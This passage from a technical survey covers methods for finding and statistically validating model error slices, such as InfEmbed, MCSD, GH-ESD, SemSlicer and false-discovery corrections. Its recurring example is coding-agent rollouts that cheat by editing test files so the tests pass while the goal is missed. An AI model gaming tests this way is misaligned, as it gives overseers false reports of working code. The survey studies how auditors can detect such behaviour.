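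The mixture model also doesn't always beat simpler methods. Sorting the examples by confusion-matrix cell did better on slices caused by a shortcut, such as the chest drain. This sorting needs no embedding, so it is a sensible first step. In the coding example, the cell "passes the tests, misses the goal" contains exactly the 50 cheats, though it doesn't show what they have in common.

### Other definitions of a coherent group

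PlaneSpot, proposed by Plumb and colleagues, removes most of the dimensions that would otherwise obscure the loss-related signal. Working on one class at a time, it compresses the classifier's activations for each example to two numbers with scvis, a technique biologists use to tell cell types apart. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. A mixture model then clusters the resulting points, and a criterion that penalizes extra clusters determines how many there are.

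PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors. By that rule, the group of 80 rollouts, 50 of which are cheats, scores 0.625 × 50, or about 31, while the group of 500 that contains the same 50 cheats scores 0.1 × 50, or 5. The method needs no image-text model, and a person can inspect the two-dimensional map. But it doesn't describe the clusters, and it can't recover a distinction lost in the compression to two dimensions.

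Both methods treat examples as similar when their embeddings are similar. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, want the errors in a slice to share a cause instead. They look for causes in the training data. The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if developers removed z′ and retrained:

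$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. InfEmbed treats two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples help and hurt the model on both. A list of every training example's influence on an error would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed computes a shorter vector for each example, usually of 100 numbers, whose dot products approximate the influences. It then groups these vectors with k-means.

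This also removes the need for a weight like γ. If only the last layer of the classifier counts, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;\times\;x^{\top}x'$$

where x is the last-layer representation, y is the true label written as ones and zeros, and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Take two images with the same x that both belong to class A, and suppose the classifier gives A a probability of 0.1 each time. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9) for both, and the first factor is 1.62. For a correct image of class A with a probability of 0.95, it is 0.09. For an image of class B that the classifier confidently takes for A, it is −1.62. So examples with the same kind of error attract each other, and those with opposite errors repel.

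Groups of examples whose errors share a cause can look odd. Wang and colleagues ran a version of InfEmbed that keeps splitting groups until it finds ones below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size. They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet test pictures with a classifier that was 69% accurate. It returned 25 slices containing 954 pictures, on which the classifier was 34.9% accurate. One slice mixed vine snakes with analog clocks. The training pictures that most harmed the classifier's predictions on this slice all showed a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a snake. A method that groups by appearance would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

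A slice can also reveal faulty labels. In a set of news articles, a classifier was 3% accurate on a slice of 139 articles. Nearly all were labeled "science and technology", but the classifier usually answered "business". The articles were about Google, Intel and similar companies, so the classifier may well have been right. Similarly, when a proxy and a reference signal disagree on a slice, the reference may be wrong.

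InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and its training data, so an outside auditor who can only send queries cannot use it. Computing H also takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used only two parts of the network, which together have 8.9 million parameters.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure a slice's coherence by its compactness. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then divide the number of links inside the slice by the number of members. The result is high when the members are mostly one another's neighbours. They argue that compactness tracks meaning better than variance does. In a set of celebrity photographs, blond men had a higher variance than blond people in general, even though they are the narrower group, whereas compactness correctly rated blond men as more coherent.

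Their method, MCSD, searches directly for a group with both high loss and many internal links:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j q_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n,\quad 0\le w_i\le 1$$

Here lᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, λ sets the weight on coherence, and α is the largest share of the data the slice may include. The weights w measure how strongly each example belongs to the slice, which consists of the αn examples with the highest weights.

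MCSD needs only a loss, so it also works outside classification, and a disagreement score would work equally well in place of the loss. For a system that detects pedestrians in street scenes, it returned pictures taken at night. For a toxic-comment classifier, it returned toxic comments that the classifier labeled with 25% accuracy, compared with 61% for toxic comments overall. Most of the comments in this slice were positive about minority groups. Yu and colleagues got that description by asking ChatGPT how the slice differed from other toxic comments, then checked it themselves.

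The user has to choose the slice's size in advance. In the coding example, a slice with α = 8% can hold all 80 rollouts that changed test files. With α = 5%, MCSD would probably return only the 50 cheats and create the zebra problem again. With α = 10%, it would have to add 20 unrelated rollouts. MCSD also finds one slice at a time, so the user must remove each slice and run it again to find the next.

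### Grouping by the concepts a model uses

None of these clustering methods explains how the classifier arrived at its mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses this with a concept bottleneck model. This type of classifier first predicts a list of human-readable concepts, such as "blond hair" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

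CB-SLICE starts from the examples that the classifier gets wrong. To find which concepts matter, it sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the predicted class probabilities ŷ move:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is present, and D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the largest effects for each class and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. Extra terms in the objective reward clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Each slice's description consists of the concepts whose alteration would do most to change which slice its members belong to.

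Comparing those concepts with their true values shows whether the model mispredicted a concept or predicted the concepts correctly and still gave the wrong answer. Konforti and colleagues built a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and gives their sum. In one slice, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but got the sum wrong. The pairs in this slice were not red, while 90 per cent of the training examples with two 1s were, so the model had rarely seen that combination of concepts. More varied pictures of 3s would help with the first error, and more uncoloured pairs of 1s with the second.

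The concepts can also reveal that errors have a different cause from the expected one. One well-known test set pairs land birds with land backgrounds and water birds with water. In one slice of misclassified land birds, Konforti and colleagues traced the errors to size. The model had wrongly classified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The model classified about 80% of land birds in front of water correctly, even though the background was a plausible source of error.

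CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model and a complete set of concept labels. Like an attribute search, it can't detect a property that is missing from the list. Because it clusters only errors, its slices don't show how often the model succeeds on similar examples.

### Proposing descriptions and then checking them

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order and begins with the description. It covers object detection, where the model has to find each object in an image and an error concerns one object rather than the whole image. A language model generates descriptions of ways the detector might fail. Some, such as "bicycle at night", come from general knowledge of the task, and others come from patterns in machine-written captions of a sample of the images.

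A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The score compares the model's preference for answering "yes" with its preference for "no":

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a line of error against score in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this check. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend, and "cars hidden by trees" failed because there were too few examples.

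Full sentences can express relations that tags cannot. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "hidden" don't show that a person is partly hiding the bicycle. On the same images, GH-ESD returned 102 slices, few enough for a person to read their descriptions in an afternoon, while HiBug2, which tags objects and searches through combinations of tags, returned 3,666.

The check is fairly easy to pass. It takes the steepest slope from many windows, some of which may hold only five objects, so chance alone will sometimes produce a steep one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation, with similar results. The trend test suits properties that vary by degree. Whether an agent edits a test file is a yes-or-no property, so most scores would lie near 0 or 1, and directly comparing the two groups would be a better check.

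For unknown side effects, the source of the hypotheses is a greater concern, because GH-ESD tests only the failures that the language model suggests. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, hypotheses from general knowledge alone did about three times as well as hypotheses drawn from the data alone. That is encouraging for familiar weaknesses like darkness and clutter, but hypotheses from general knowledge are likely to miss an exploit that nobody has seen before.

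### Growing a slice from a few known members

A person who reads transcripts may come across one odd case and want to find the rest. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, study a way to do this with as few human judgments as possible. It starts from a few examples that an annotator has marked as in or out of the slice:

1. Train a small classifier to predict membership of the slice.
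2. Pick the example about which that classifier is least certain.
3. Ask the annotator whether it belongs, add the answer to the training data, and repeat.

They tested this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using slices people had already defined. The small classifier took as input either the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses those activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. On several slices, requesting labels for the examples the classifier was least certain about gave competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice labels, and clearly beat requesting labels for random examples.

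The best result on comments that readers disagreed with was 85.8% accuracy, which took careful tuning and 250 labels out of 12,504. A simpler classifier on sparse-autoencoder features needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0%. Slices about an identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share vocabulary. Some slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

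Accuracy can be misleading when the slice is small. A classifier that always answers "not a cheat" is 95% accurate on the 1,000 coding rollouts but finds no cheats. Zhang, Wald and colleagues also start with some known members of the slice, so their method expands a slice that somebody has already discovered. It would be useful after a random audit has found a few cases.

### Choosing a method

For agent transcripts, it makes sense to start by searching the logged actions, because the search takes little compute and every slice comes with a description. Clustering can then look for groups that the logged actions don't capture. Either way, a slice's error rate should be calculated from every example that fits its description, rather than from the examples the algorithm returned.

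| Data | Labels and access needed | Description of the slice | Method | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables, including logs of agents' actions | A score for each row | Yes, as conditions on columns | Slice Finder | Misses any property without a column |
| Images, or other data with a matching text embedding | True labels and predictions | Yes, from a list of phrases | Domino | Collects only the errors, or picks a misleading phrase |
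| Images | True labels and the classifier's activations | No, but gives a map to inspect | PlaneSpot | Loses distinctions when it compresses to two dimensions |
| Images or text | True labels, gradients and training data | No, but points to harmful training examples | InfEmbed | High cost, and groups that are hard to interpret |
| Any data with a useful embedding | A loss or disagreement score | No | MCSD | Slice size depends on a setting |
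| Images with concept labels | A concept bottleneck model | Yes, as right and wrong concepts | CB-SLICE | Misses concepts that are not on the list |
| Objects within images | An error score for each object | Yes, as a sentence | GH-ESD | Misses failures that the language model does not suggest |
| Text | Some known members and an annotator | The annotator supplies it | Active slice discovery | Cannot start without a known slice |

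## Testing whether a discovered slice is real

A slice discovery method returns a list of worst slices even when the model has no weak spots, because some group always has the lowest performance. A reported slice is a false discovery if its apparent difference does not hold for the group described. Some false discoveries are accidents of a long search and disappear on new data. Others are real clusters with a wrong description, and the model does well on most of the examples that fit that description. Statistical corrections help only with the first kind.

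False discoveries are common. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested existing methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. For example, a pattern might be that a model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than a fifth of the time. On average, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers suggest that these methods may treat a few striking examples as evidence of a general pattern.

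### The worst of 1,000 slices

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every kind of input, and a search compares 1,000 slices of 50 examples each. A slice contains 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 errors. Chance therefore moves a typical slice's accuracy up or down by about 6 points. The worst of the 1,000 slices has about 20 errors, so its measured accuracy is about 60%, 20 points below the model's true accuracy. A developer who saw only that slice would wrongly conclude that the model has a serious weakness.

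The usual safeguard is a p-value, the probability that a slice with no real problem would do at least this badly. A test at the 5% level flags any slice with a p-value below 0.05, so it flags about 5% of the sound slices, or 50 here. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact figure is 31 with a cut-off of 16 errors and 61 with a cut-off of 15. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, apply the same calculation to 100,000 spurious patterns, of which 5,000 pass. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight tests give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

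The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each slice needs a p-value below 0.00005, which takes 23 errors out of 50 instead of 16. This lowers the chance of even one false alarm among the 1,000 slices to 3%, but it also makes real problems harder to find. A slice that really is only 60% accurate would have 20 errors on average, about the same as the unluckiest of the sound slices, so 50 examples are often too few to tell the two apart.

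| Rule | Errors needed out of 50 | Sound slices expected to pass | Chance of catching the slice that is 60% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 16 | 31 | 90% |
| Bonferroni over 1,000 slices | 23 | 0.03 | 23% |
| Ten worst slices, each tested on 50 new examples, with Bonferroni over ten | 19 | 0.025 | 53% |

The last row uses a holdout, which is data not used in the search. On new examples, an unlucky slice returns to about 80%, while a bad one stays near 60%. The correction also needs to cover only the ten shortlisted slices. The bad slice makes the shortlist about four times in five and then passes the test about two times in three.

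However, a holdout requires more data, in this case 500 new examples. If none are available and each slice's 50 examples have to be split in half, the chance of catching the bad slice falls to about one in eight, which is lower than when Bonferroni is applied to all 50 examples.

A holdout works with any search method, whereas a Bonferroni correction needs a list of slices that does not depend on the errors. Methods such as Domino use the errors to form the groups, so they don't meet that requirement. Hämäläinen and Webb warn that the result of a holdout test can depend on the split, since a pattern may happen to occur in only one of the two parts. With agent transcripts, all the rollouts of one task should go into the same part. Otherwise the holdout contains near-copies of the examples that produced the slice, and the same chance pattern appears in both parts.

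### Making the corrections less costly

Bonferroni limits the chance of making any mistake at all. In exploratory work it is often enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false slices among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

$$p_k \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

It then reports the first k slices. With α at 5% and 1,000 tests, a single strong slice must have a p-value of 0.00005 or lower to be reported, but if ten slices are strong, the tenth can have a p-value as high as 0.0005.

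The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain positive ways. Tests on overlapping slices may not meet this assumption. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows any kind of dependence. For m tests, it divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 when m is 1,000. Hämäläinen and Webb note that this can make it even more conservative than some methods that try to prevent any false positives at all.

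They also describe two ways to use the tests more efficiently. One is to leave out slices that could never pass. Even if the model gets all six examples in a slice wrong, the p-value in the example above is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, which misses the Bonferroni threshold. Testing slices this small therefore only adds to the number of tests. The other is to use a looser threshold for simple descriptions. In the earlier example of twenty attributes with five values each, plain Bonferroni sets the same threshold, 0.00000034, for single conditions, pairs and triples. Dividing the 5% equally among the three levels raises the threshold for single conditions to 0.00017, about 490 times as high, but makes the threshold for triples about three times stricter.

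More data also helps, and the amount needed rises slowly with the number of tests. By a standard approximation, a Bonferroni test over 1,000 slices needs about 3.6 times as many examples per slice as a single test to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given difference. A test over a million slices needs about six times as many as a single test.

Many audits are still too small. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions about documents containing tables of staff, projects and codes. Their procedure, JANUS, compares error rates on questions with and without a property, such as needing a long chain of lookups. It then shuffles the yes/no property labels among the examples to measure how large a gap can arise by chance. Properties with larger gaps than the shuffled labels produce are tested on held-out examples, where the gap must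 be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

In an audit of 160 questions, the model got 65% wrong when it had to follow a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise. The gap was 67 percentage points in the half used to search for slices and 48 in the holdout. Some shrinkage is typical, because selecting the largest gaps tends to pick ones that chance has inflated.

JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks, where it checked 7 and 41 properties, but this is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of the same size, it confirmed a real gap of 10 points less than 4% of the time, and the gap had to be 36 to 47 points for that rate to reach 80%. The shuffling also led to more false confirmations than Benjamini–Hochberg did. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns from the data for one of the benchmarks, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern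 in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Increasing the number of shuffled properties from 100 to 1,000 lowered a similar rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

### Alpha-investing in Slice Finder

Slice Finder, the attribute search described earlier, does not know in advance how many slices it will test, because it stops when its list is long enough. Chung and colleagues therefore use a method called α-investing. The search starts with a budget of false-alarm probability, say 5%, and each test stakes some of it. A slice that passes earns a payout, which allows more generous tests later on. A slice that fails costs the search its stake. The procedure controls the ratio

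$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(V)}{\mathbb{E}(R)}\le\alpha$$

where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the number of all discoveries.

Slice Finder risks its whole budget on every test, a policy called best-foot-forward. If the budget starts at 5% and each passing slice adds another 5 percentage points, Slice Finder tests the first slice at just under the 5% level. If that slice passes, it tests the next at about 9%. If the second slice fails, the budget is gone and no later slice can pass.

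Using the whole error budget on early tests is reasonable when the real problems come early, and Slice Finder tests the simplest and largest slices first. On census data, this policy gave slightly more accurate slices than Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. It seems less suitable for hidden side effects, because an exploit that takes three conditions to describe and affects few rollouts would be tested late. A policy that saves part of its budget for later tests would be safer.

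Slice Finder's minimum effect size is still needed, because a small p-value does not show that a difference is large. With a million examples, a difference of half a point can be highly significant but not worth investigating.

### The significance filter in SubROC

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, combine a holdout with a randomization test. SubROC searches combinations of attributes for groups on which a yes-or-no classifier has an unusually low AUC. It then filters the candidates on a separate validation set:

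1. Find the members of the candidate group in the validation set, and measure how far their AUC falls below the overall figure.
2. Draw 1,000 random subsets of the validation set with the same size and the same balance of positive and negative cases.
3. Take as the p-value the share of those subsets that do at least as badly as the group.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all the candidates at the 5% level.

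The random subsets have to match the group in size and balance of cases, because AUC varies much more in small groups and also depends on that balance. Siegl and colleagues compared a basic search, which ranks groups by their AUC alone, with the full version, which also favours large and balanced groups. Both searches had a minimum group size of 20.

| Dataset | Rows | Basic search: average size of top five groups | Basic search: groups that pass | Full version: groups that pass |
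| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 of 5 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0 of 5 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0 of 5 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 41 |

The basic search returned groups barely above the minimum size. On the Census data, their AUC averaged 0.95 below the overall figure, a catastrophic failure if real, but four of the five groups failed the test. The top five groups from the full version averaged 6,753 members, with an average gap of only 0.05, and all passed. On datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples to search, the filter rejected almost every group.

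The number of random subsets limits how small a p-value can be. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) notes for similar tests that a p-value from B repetitions cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.001 for 1,000 subsets. With 100 candidates, a lone real group could not pass, because it would need a p-value below 0.0001. For any to pass, at least 11 groups would have to reach the minimum together. SubROC avoids this by allowing a p-value of zero when none of the random subsets does as badly, but that overstates the evidence. About 10,400 subsets would solve the problem without this distortion.

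### Testing again at every checkpoint

Searching for side effects throughout training multiplies the number of tests. Testing 1,000 slices at 20 checkpoints takes 20,000 tests, which produce about 1,000 false alarms at an uncorrected 5% significance level. Comparing every pair of checkpoints takes 190,000 tests. Even a single unaffected slice has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 independent tests, so a team that keeps testing until it finds a side effect will usually find one even if none exists.

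Tests at different checkpoints are also rarely independent. If developers reuse the same prompts and a slice's 50 prompts happen to be hard, the slice looks bad at every checkpoint. Bad scores at 20 checkpoints would then reflect one unlucky draw of prompts, not 20 separate confirmations. Comparing each slice with its own score at the first checkpoint removes the effect of hard prompts, but a slice that was lucky there will seem to decline at every later checkpoint. Selecting the slices with the steepest declines will therefore pick many that simply had a lucky start.

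Madras and colleagues use a measure of evidence that suits repeated testing better. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. It works like the winnings from a $1 bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. They compute it from a p-value as

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 turns $1 into $5, and a p-value of 0.5 turns it into 71 cents. The winnings from one batch become the stake for the next, so the e-values multiply. Three new batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. The team can decide after each batch whether to go on, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

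Madras and colleagues report the k slices with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk). Here K is the number of hypotheses the search may test and α is the allowed false discovery rate. With K at 100 and α at 10%, a single slice needs an e-value of 1,000, while eight slices together need at least 125 each. The limit on the false discovery rate holds even if the slices overlap. Applying the method to a training run would require new rollouts at each checkpoint. The product of the e-values across checkpoints could then show that a slice did worse at some point during training, but not when.

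In experiments, the correction brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target. It also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries, partly because half the queries now went to testing. A more elaborate method, DISCO, adjusts to the number of hypotheses it has actually tested, so it finds more of the real patterns. The tradeoff is that the part of the search that chooses what to test next receives the evidence only in coarse categories.

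### How often people describe a slice correctly

None of these corrections checks whether a person understands what the slice contains. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with a user study at Carnegie Mellon University.

Johnson and colleagues trained an image model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and chose five types of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each type, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they also drew four random sets of images from the model's errors for each type, which brought the total to 60 slices.

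The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, with up to 20 images from each, without knowing which method had produced them. For every slice, they described one group of images on which they thought the model did badly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

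Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on a wider set of images. They used CLIP, the image-and-text model that Domino also uses, to rank all the images of an object by their similarity to a description. They looked at up to 80 of the closest images and kept the first 40 that matched the description. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They required at least 15 matching images to test a hypothesis, and found enough for 136 of the 180.

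Of these, 51% were correct overall, with 35% correct for the random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant. The baseline matters because a person who looks through random errors already describes a real weakness about a third of the time.

Domino and PlaneSpot slices were easier to describe than random samples of errors. On average, participants said their description matched about 13 of the 20 images in a slice, compared with 9 of 20 random errors. But the number of matching images did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct (the correlation was 0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two methods.

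People also saw different things in the same images. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices (for example, "broccoli on pizza"), and all three descriptions differed for 30%. In a pilot study without the one-group rule, people often joined two groups with "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. Some slices may therefore contain more than one pattern, so it could be worth testing several people's descriptions.

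The percentages depend heavily on how the matching images are found. CLIP tends to select clear, typical views, which are easier for the model to recognize. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of the images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways.

| Images used to test the description | Comparison | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
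| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest to the description | Images closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the description | All images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The methods rank in the same order each time, but the share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68%, so the ranking is better supported than any of the percentages. The study is also small and covers only everyday objects. Specialists might do better with images or transcripts from their own field.

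### Selected and complete slices

Johnson and colleagues think the misleading slices come from how the methods work. A method that looks for high error can pick the mistakes out of a group on which the model does well overall, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

A holdout may not catch this. If the rule for assigning examples to a slice uses the true label and the model's prediction, as Domino's does, it will pick out the mistakes in the new data too, so the slice will again have low accuracy and pass. A slice that contains only the cheating rollouts from the coding example would also show 100% disagreement on any holdout.

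The remedy is again to measure every example that fits the description, instead of only those the algorithm returned.

The description has to be precise enough for somebody else to apply. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required that at least one person be visible, and that either the person be holding food or the giraffe have some in its mouth. Their annotators did not know whether the model had recognized the giraffe. Someone who did know might be quicker to see the property in the failures.

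For text, a language model can do the collecting. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, present a tool called SemSlicer that turns a phrase into a complete slice. The user might suspect that a toxicity classifier makes too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments about Saudi Arabia's influence or the direction that Turkey has taken. SemSlicer instead works as follows:

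1. It turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?", which a person can edit.
2. It picks eight varied examples from the data, and a strong language model answers the question for each.
3. A smaller model sees the question and these examples, and labels every text in the dataset.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known membership. The best automatic version had an average F1 score of 72%, and human editing raised this to 76%. Labeling 6,000 online comments for one slice took about 13 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes may have been errors by the human labelers, since Yang and colleagues judged that 24 of 40 comments it had seemingly included in error did belong.

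The models under test did significantly worse on seven of the 26 true slices. SemSlicer's labels were good enough to reveal all seven, with one false alarm. Each comparison was tested at the 5% level, apparently without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a false alarm or two would not be surprising.

Rough labels can be enough to reveal a real difference. Suppose a labeler finds 64 of the 80 rollouts that changed test files, and 40 of those 64 are cheats. It also wrongly includes 30 honest rollouts that didn't change test files. The measured cheating rate is then 40 out of 94, or 43%, which is below the true 62.5% but still far above the 1.1% among the remaining 906 rollouts. The comparison is only reliable if the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to whether the rollout cheated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also warn that a group can show a high error rate because a model has detected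 the property where it is absent.

Slice descriptions often need rewriting. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". After reading them, the researcher realized that the relevant texts were about power imbalances, and searching for those worked much better. Such revision is useful, but each new wording is another test. If the results influence the wording, the final version needs to be tested on data that nobody has looked at yet.

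### A checklist for a reported slice

A complete slice with a high failure rate shows that a property and a failure occur together, but Repantis and colleagues stress that passing their checks does not establish a cause. Agents might cheat more often on Python repairs because of the language, or because those tasks happen to have editable tests. Developers can test this by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same, for example by making the test files read-only on the same tasks. For reward models, they can do this with edited pairs of responses.

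1. Before searching, set aside a holdout, and keep all rollouts of the same task together.
2. Count every slice, checkpoint and wording tried, and correct for the total.
3. Write a description that a stranger could apply.
4. Collect all the examples that fit it, or a random sample of them, without looking at their scores.
5. Compare their failure rate with that of the examples that do not fit.
6. If no slice passes, work out how large a difference the data could have revealed.
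7. If the cause matters, edit only the suspected property and measure again.

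## Estimating what the methods miss

Holdouts and corrections can show that a reported slice is real, but not how many real slices the method missed. Measuring recall, the share of the real problems that a method finds, requires a count of all the problems, which developers don't normally have. Researchers therefore measure recall on models whose failures they already know. They can plant failures, which gives them a complete but artificial list, or use failures that people have labelled, which are more realistic but never complete.

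### Planted slices in image classifiers

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 planted problems. They started from photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second brain recordings that already had detailed labels, and altered the data to create three kinds of weak slice:

- A rare slice makes up only 1–10% of its class.
- A correlation slice arises when the label is correlated with some other property, as collapsed lungs are with chest drains. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.
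- A noisy-label slice has wrong labels on 1–30% of its examples.

They trained a model on each altered dataset and kept the case if accuracy on the planted slice was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. A trained model may also have weak slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those, so they also simulated models that fail on the planted slice and otherwise make errors only at random.

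Domino found 36% of the slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. The scoring looked only at the ten highest-ranked examples in each group, so a method could leave out most of a slice and still get a perfect score. Even so, Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who created Domino, warn that tools like it could give developers a false sense of security.

Plumb and colleagues argued in 2022 that these results, from the same year, were probably too optimistic because each model had only one planted slice. Their test, SpotCheck, uses computer-drawn images of simple shapes, and the classifier predicts whether an image contains a square. They planted one to three blind spots per model by mislabeling every training image with a certain combination of features. They checked that the model was about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong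 inside them. This makes the list of failures complete, which is not possible with real photographs.

SpotCheck also has a stricter measure of success. For a true blind spot Ψ and the groups Ψ̂₁, Ψ̂₂ and so on that a method returns, recall is

$$\frac{\big|\big(\bigcup_{k\in K}\hat\Psi_k\big)\cap\Psi\big|}{|\Psi|}\qquad\text{where}\quad K=\Big\{k:\ \frac{|\hat\Psi_k\cap\Psi|}{|\hat\Psi_k|}\ge 0.8\Big\}$$

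A method has found a blind spot if the groups that lie at least 80% inside it together cover at least 80% of it. Suppose a blind spot has 100 images, and the method returns one group of 40 images, 36 of them from the blind spot, and another of 50, with 45 from the blind spot. If the groups don't overlap, they cover 81 of the 100 images, so the method has found the blind spot. The first group alone would cover only 36, which is too few, even though its ten top-ranked images might all come from the blind spot.

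Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 of these models. The methods included Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss, and Barlow, which uses a decision tree. The team then repeated the test on photographs, with blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Blind spots found, drawn shapes | Reported groups that were false, drawn shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
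| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half the blind spots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. Success on drawn shapes also did not reliably predict success on photographs, since Spotlight beat Domino on the shapes but did much worse on the photographs.

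As the number of blind spots grew from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them. Much of the failure came from merging separate blind spots. If a method combines two blind spots of 100 images each into one group of 200, only half of the group belongs to either blind spot, so the method is counted as finding neither, even though the model fails on every image in the group. This matters for side effects because a model trained on a flawed reward may well learn several exploits at once. Most methods were also worse at finding blind spots that took more features to describe, and all of them had trouble with a blind spot that depended on the position of the square.

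### Expert-defined slices and newer methods

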